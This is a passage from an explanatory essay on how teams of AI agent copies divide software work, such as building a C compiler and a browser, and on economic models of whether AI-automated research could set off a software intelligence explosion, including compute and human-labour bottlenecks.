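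The longer conversation alone doesn't explain the decline, because in this test Li and colleagues added meaningless text so that every team read the same amount. But the sample was tiny. Each team answered 17 questions per subject three times, so four copies and eight differed by only four correct answers, 37 against 33. This is the least relevant of the experiments here, because the models date from 2024 and the copies discussed one question instead of dividing a larger job.

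Other ways of passing information can support much larger teams. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues in which each agent passed its work only to certain other agents. Performance rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of agents grew into the hundreds or thousands. Beyond a certain size, adding agents helped little, but the agents no longer had more conversation than they could handle.

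### A compiler for $20,000

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on short tasks. Some large software projects provide evidence about newer models and longer jobs, but they had no control group.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a *compiler*, a program that turns source code into instructions a chip can run. The copies produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of Linux, a widely used operating system, for three types of processor. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that the project took two weeks.

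The agents cost about $20,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or 20 cents per line. If all 16 worked around the clock, each cost about $3.70 an hour, close to the $4 an hour estimated earlier for Peter Steinberger's agents at normal speed. The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own time.

The agents wrote the compiler, but according to the blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, Carlini had to design the tests, working environment and feedback that let them continue without him. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) makes the same qualification in its title.

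The compiler works on demanding programs, including the databases SQLite and Postgres. Carlini couldn't get the agents to fix some gaps, such as the lack of a compiler for 16-bit x86 code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. A review by an experienced outsider like Lattner is better evidence of the code's quality than its number of lines.

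Nobody measured how long one agent would have taken, so the project doesn't show how much the other 15 helped. A single agent would have needed 32 weeks if the 16 agents had divided the work perfectly, but only 16 weeks if coordination or duplicated work had wasted half their time.

### A browser written by hundreds of agents

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a larger experiment at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Hundreds of agents worked on a single project at the same time and wrote over a million lines of code. One such project was FastRender, a web browser the agents built from scratch. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) puts the number of parallel agents in the thousands.

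Cursor's first attempt to organise the agents failed, according to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026). All agents had equal status and used *locks*, which reserve part of a project so that no other agent can change it. The agents spent too much time waiting for locks and tended to avoid risks. Amdahl's law applies to the waiting, because agents that need the same lock have to work one at a time.

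Cursor then introduced a hierarchy. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's article, explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks and workers carried them out. The workers didn't have to agree on a plan with hundreds of others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. But a judge based on the same model may miss the workers' mistakes, because copies tend to make the same errors.

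Lin reports that the agents wrote trillions of tokens. Steinberger's agents would have cost roughly 50 cents per million tokens at normal speed, and at that rate each trillion would cost about $500,000. This estimate is very rough, because Cursor may have used different models and a different mix of input and output, but it suggests that each line of code cost more than in the compiler project.

ZenML says the agents wrote the browser's million lines in a week. That output shows the structure kept many agents busy, but it is weak evidence of the browser's quality, since a poorly organised team may write the same feature several times. A browser also has to be fast, secure and able to handle badly written web pages, and a line count measures none of these.

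### Why existing tests make a job divisible

A good set of tests reduces the coordinator's work by making it much easier to split the work, merge it and find conflicts. Each failing test defines a separate task that is finished when the test passes. An agent can use the tests to check its own work, and rerunning all of them after each change shows whether that change broke another agent's part.

Compilers suit this approach because programmers have spent decades writing C programs with known results. One agent can work on a test of loops while another works on a test of decimal numbers. Browser developers also share a large public collection of tests for web standards.

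A single large test is much harder to divide. If Linux doesn't start, all 16 agents may look for the same bug and overwrite each other's fixes. A developer can divide the problem by compiling most of Linux with an existing, trusted compiler and only a few files with the new one. Any new failure must then involve those few files, so different agents can investigate different groups of files.

Translating an existing program into another language is especially easy to divide, because the old version already settles the design and what each part should do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, reported a port of 535,496 lines in 11 days with about 50 workflows. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, compared with about 7,000 for the C compiler. The projects differ too much for a fair comparison, but having a finished program to copy probably explains part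 of the gap. Tests written in JavaScript can also run unchanged on both the old and new versions.

Lattner's review of the C compiler likewise concludes that rewriting and translating software are becoming natural tasks for AI, while design and long-term maintenance are becoming more important for people. Agents will probably find it harder to divide the work on a new product when nobody has yet decided what counts as correct. Even a program that passes every test may be slow or hard to maintain if the tests don't cover those qualities.

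### More code, fewer extra releases

Writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to choose what to build, review the changes and decide when the product is ready. If agents speed up only the coding, the time spent on these other steps limits how much faster the whole process can get, as Amdahl's law describes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else took as long as before. Releases would then become 1.3 times as frequent if coding had originally taken up about 36% of the work:

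1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.3

Even if coding took no time, releases would become only about 1.6 times as frequent (1 ÷ 0.64). To release more often than that, a company would have to speed up the other 64%, for example by automating more of its testing or letting agents release small changes without a person's approval.

The 36% is an illustration, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Developers might put more into each release, write code they later throw away, or start projects that weren't worth their time before. The 180% is also the top of a range, and a smaller increase would mean coding made up a larger share of the work. If coding had become only twice as fast, the same 30% rise in releases would put its share at about 46%.

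## What happens when copies work on making AI more efficient

A developer can have copies of its model do AI research. If the copies find a way to run the model with less compute, the same chips can run more copies, which may then find further efficiency gains. A *software intelligence explosion* is a version of this loop in which AI improves faster and faster without new chips.

A simple formula from the economics of innovation shows when the loop would speed up. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the number of copies doing research:

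Growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many copies make progress 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), so a year of progress takes just under four months. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.3, every tenfold gain in efficiency halves the pace of progress for a team that stays the same size.

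On fixed hardware, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that efficiency starts out growing 3x a year.

| β | Pace after a tenfold gain in efficiency | Total gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6x | 220x |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 27x |
| 0.7 | 0.6x | 13x |

With β at 0.3, the formula makes efficiency infinite after about four and a half years. Real algorithms have a limit to how efficient they can get, so the acceleration would end before then. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use the distance to that limit as one of the main inputs to their forecast, along with the initial speed-up from automating research.

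The formula may also overstate how fast the copies multiply. A threefold gain in training efficiency typically makes tokens only about 1.7 times cheaper. If that holds, L grows with the square root of A, and growth accelerates only if λ is more than twice β. But the developer could also use the savings in training to make each copy more capable, which the formula leaves out.

### Have past returns been high enough?

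Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but history gives an estimate of their ratio. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case:

λ ÷ β = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly gain in research effort)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses growth of 3x a year for both research effort and AI efficiency, which gives a ratio of 1, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. The figure for research effort combines staff numbers, which grew 2x to 3x a year at leading developers, with computing capacity, which grew about 3.3x.

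The answer changes a lot with the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year for all stages of training would give a ratio of 2.1, well above the threshold. The 1.5x a year that Cunningham and colleagues quote for small-scale pretraining would give about 0.4.

Davidson and Houlden build on a 2025 paper in which Eth and Davidson argue that fully automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. The case is strongest if efficiency has grown faster than the research effort behind it, because an AI workforce that grew in step with efficiency would then more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. In a 2024 survey of estimates of the returns to research effort, Erdil and colleagues found that returns this high are possible, but the evidence was mixed across fields.

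Even a ratio well above 1 wouldn't be conclusive, because these estimates come from years when the numbers of researchers and chips both grew. In a software-only loop, the number of researchers would grow without any increase in chips.

### Dividing research among a million copies

A constant λ also implies that enough copies can make research go as fast as anyone likes. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make a year of progress in less than nine hours, which is impossible if the work includes a training run that takes weeks.

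In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that growth models have overlooked this limit. A factory can double its output by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this *parallelisation technology*. They include simulators for testing many designs at once and systems for coordinating teams of agents.

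In Trammell's model, the pace of research depends on the number of researchers or the number that current tools can put to use, whichever is smaller. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being studied, the explosion takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

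Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy doesn't need years of training, and it can read every other copy's code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over research. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, as the experiments on repeated attempts showed, so λ could be lower for copies than it has been for people. Trammell thinks developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

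Almost no data exists on how the limit changes. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period. A short period would help separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas running out. The team experiments in the previous section don't show how the limit changes, because few of their tasks resembled research.

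### Experiments need chips too

An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, and tests take a lot of computation. This is partly why final training runs make up so little of research spending. A thousand times as many copies could propose a thousand times as many experiments, but they couldn't run them all without more chips.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher can sometimes learn from a small test what a careless one would learn from a large one, or rule out an idea without testing it. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

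Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up progress by a factor of about 30 at most. The standard formula gives nearly the same limit if thinking and experiments start out equally important:

Pace = (½ × copies^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table applies this formula to other values of σ. It holds computation for experiments constant and ignores duplicated work.

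| Increase in copies | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 35x | 10x | 6x | 2x |
| 1,000x | 330x | 32x | 10x | 2x |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 32x | 2x |

σ makes a fairly small difference over the first tenfold increase in copies, but a far larger one after that. A bottleneck could therefore be hard to see in today's data and still stop an explosion. It could also take effect only after progress had become 20 or 30 times faster, which would be an enormous change even if it didn't last.

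### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method estimates σ from how companies respond to changes in prices. Suppose the price of computation halves relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimizes its costs will use about six times as much computation per researcher if σ is 2.58, but about the same amount as before if σ is close to zero. Computation did become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that researchers and computation replace each other easily.

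Developers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, so Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ under that assumption. The largest models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though computation has become cheaper, but companies have kept paying for them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

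The data can't show which version is right. The version that counts raw computation is based on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' models shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The estimates of research computation are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter only if the true fraction changed over time. Both estimates could then be wrong, especially the second, because a constant fraction means that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

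Copies could also run more useful experiments on each chip if they learn to predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. The historical data covers only human researchers, so it can't show how good AI will be at this.

On these assumptions, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to exceed β. If σ is exactly 1 and thinking accounts for half of research effort, λ has to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas become *easier* to find as efficiency rises, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

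### The tasks left to people

Human researchers can become a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a limit on research when AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computation, but people have to do the rest. With L now standing for the amount of human labour, its formula is:

Maximum research capacity = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well progress on one research task can replace progress on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research capacity can rise at most 100-fold. If progress on one task can't replace progress on another at all (σ = 0), the limit is tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. Automating the last few tasks matters a great deal, because going from 90% to 99% would raise the limit at σ = 0.5 from 100-fold to 10,000-fold.

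Copies may also improve some parts of an AI system much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and copies can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computation to zero, the run still needs half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a fast improvement that fades once the part that hasn't improved uses most of the computation. They expect AI to help most where results take little computation to check. For example, a quick test shows whether a change made a program run faster. Finding a better design for large models is harder, because testing one may require a large training run.

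### Is progress accelerating yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether current models are useful enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 7 points. Since they put the ratio of λ to β at 1, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

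They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. The estimate uses an Anthropic survey in which the company's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09).

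The 9% is probably too high as an average. The engineers judged their own productivity, and their answers come from the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, or 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineers also don't make experiments run faster. If staff account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort by only about 1.6x, or 3% per point.

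The conclusion is still less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 10x a year instead of 3x, while research effort has still grown 3x, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the current figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, it would be 19%. I think the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging where things stand.

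AI companies report that agents are taking on much more research work. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, their use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long.

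More agent use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But its computing power also grew, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

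People still guide much of the work. Agents needed human help with over half of the longer tasks they completed, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Their success rates rose between January and July at most difficulty levels. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain results, so the success rates may not represent all the work its agents do.

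In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for models of its class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the free chips quickly enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI takes this as a sign that computation stays valuable when rules limit one use of it. The quick reassignment also suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, as one would expect if computation were limiting research.

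All these company figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to present their models as useful for research, since investors and customers may pay more for such models. They may also have reasons to play down the speed of progress when governments are considering new rules. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and research agents, because outsiders have almost no data on agent spending.

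### The slower loop through hardware

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software loop from two hardware loops. AI could help design better chips, and it could help produce more of them.

A software improvement can spread almost at once, because the developer can install it on every suitable chip it already owns. A better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chips, other suppliers have provided the memory, and there is a data centre with the space and power to run them. Copies can shorten the design work and perhaps plan the construction, but they can't physically build the data centre or manufacture its electrical transformers.

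Larger expansions may also take longer to arrange. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing capacity adds a year to the wait for more. In its example, a cluster that simple extrapolation would put at around 2030 arrives in about 2035 instead. Developers could keep expanding their training runs for a year or two by taking chips from other uses, but that would leave fewer for experiments and research copies.

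Local opposition can stop construction altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

The hardware loop still has a major advantage because new chips can run both copies and experiments. If σ is below 1, the software loop alone eventually runs short of experiments, however many copies it produces. World chip capacity has recently grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. A developer whose own capacity grew that much could run 2.6 times as many experiments of the same size. But if its best models grow by the same factor, so do experiments near the frontier, and it can run no more of those than before.

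Revenue from better models helps pay for more chips, which connects the two loops. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra feedback could make growth accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly, and they exclude those loops from the 15% calculation.
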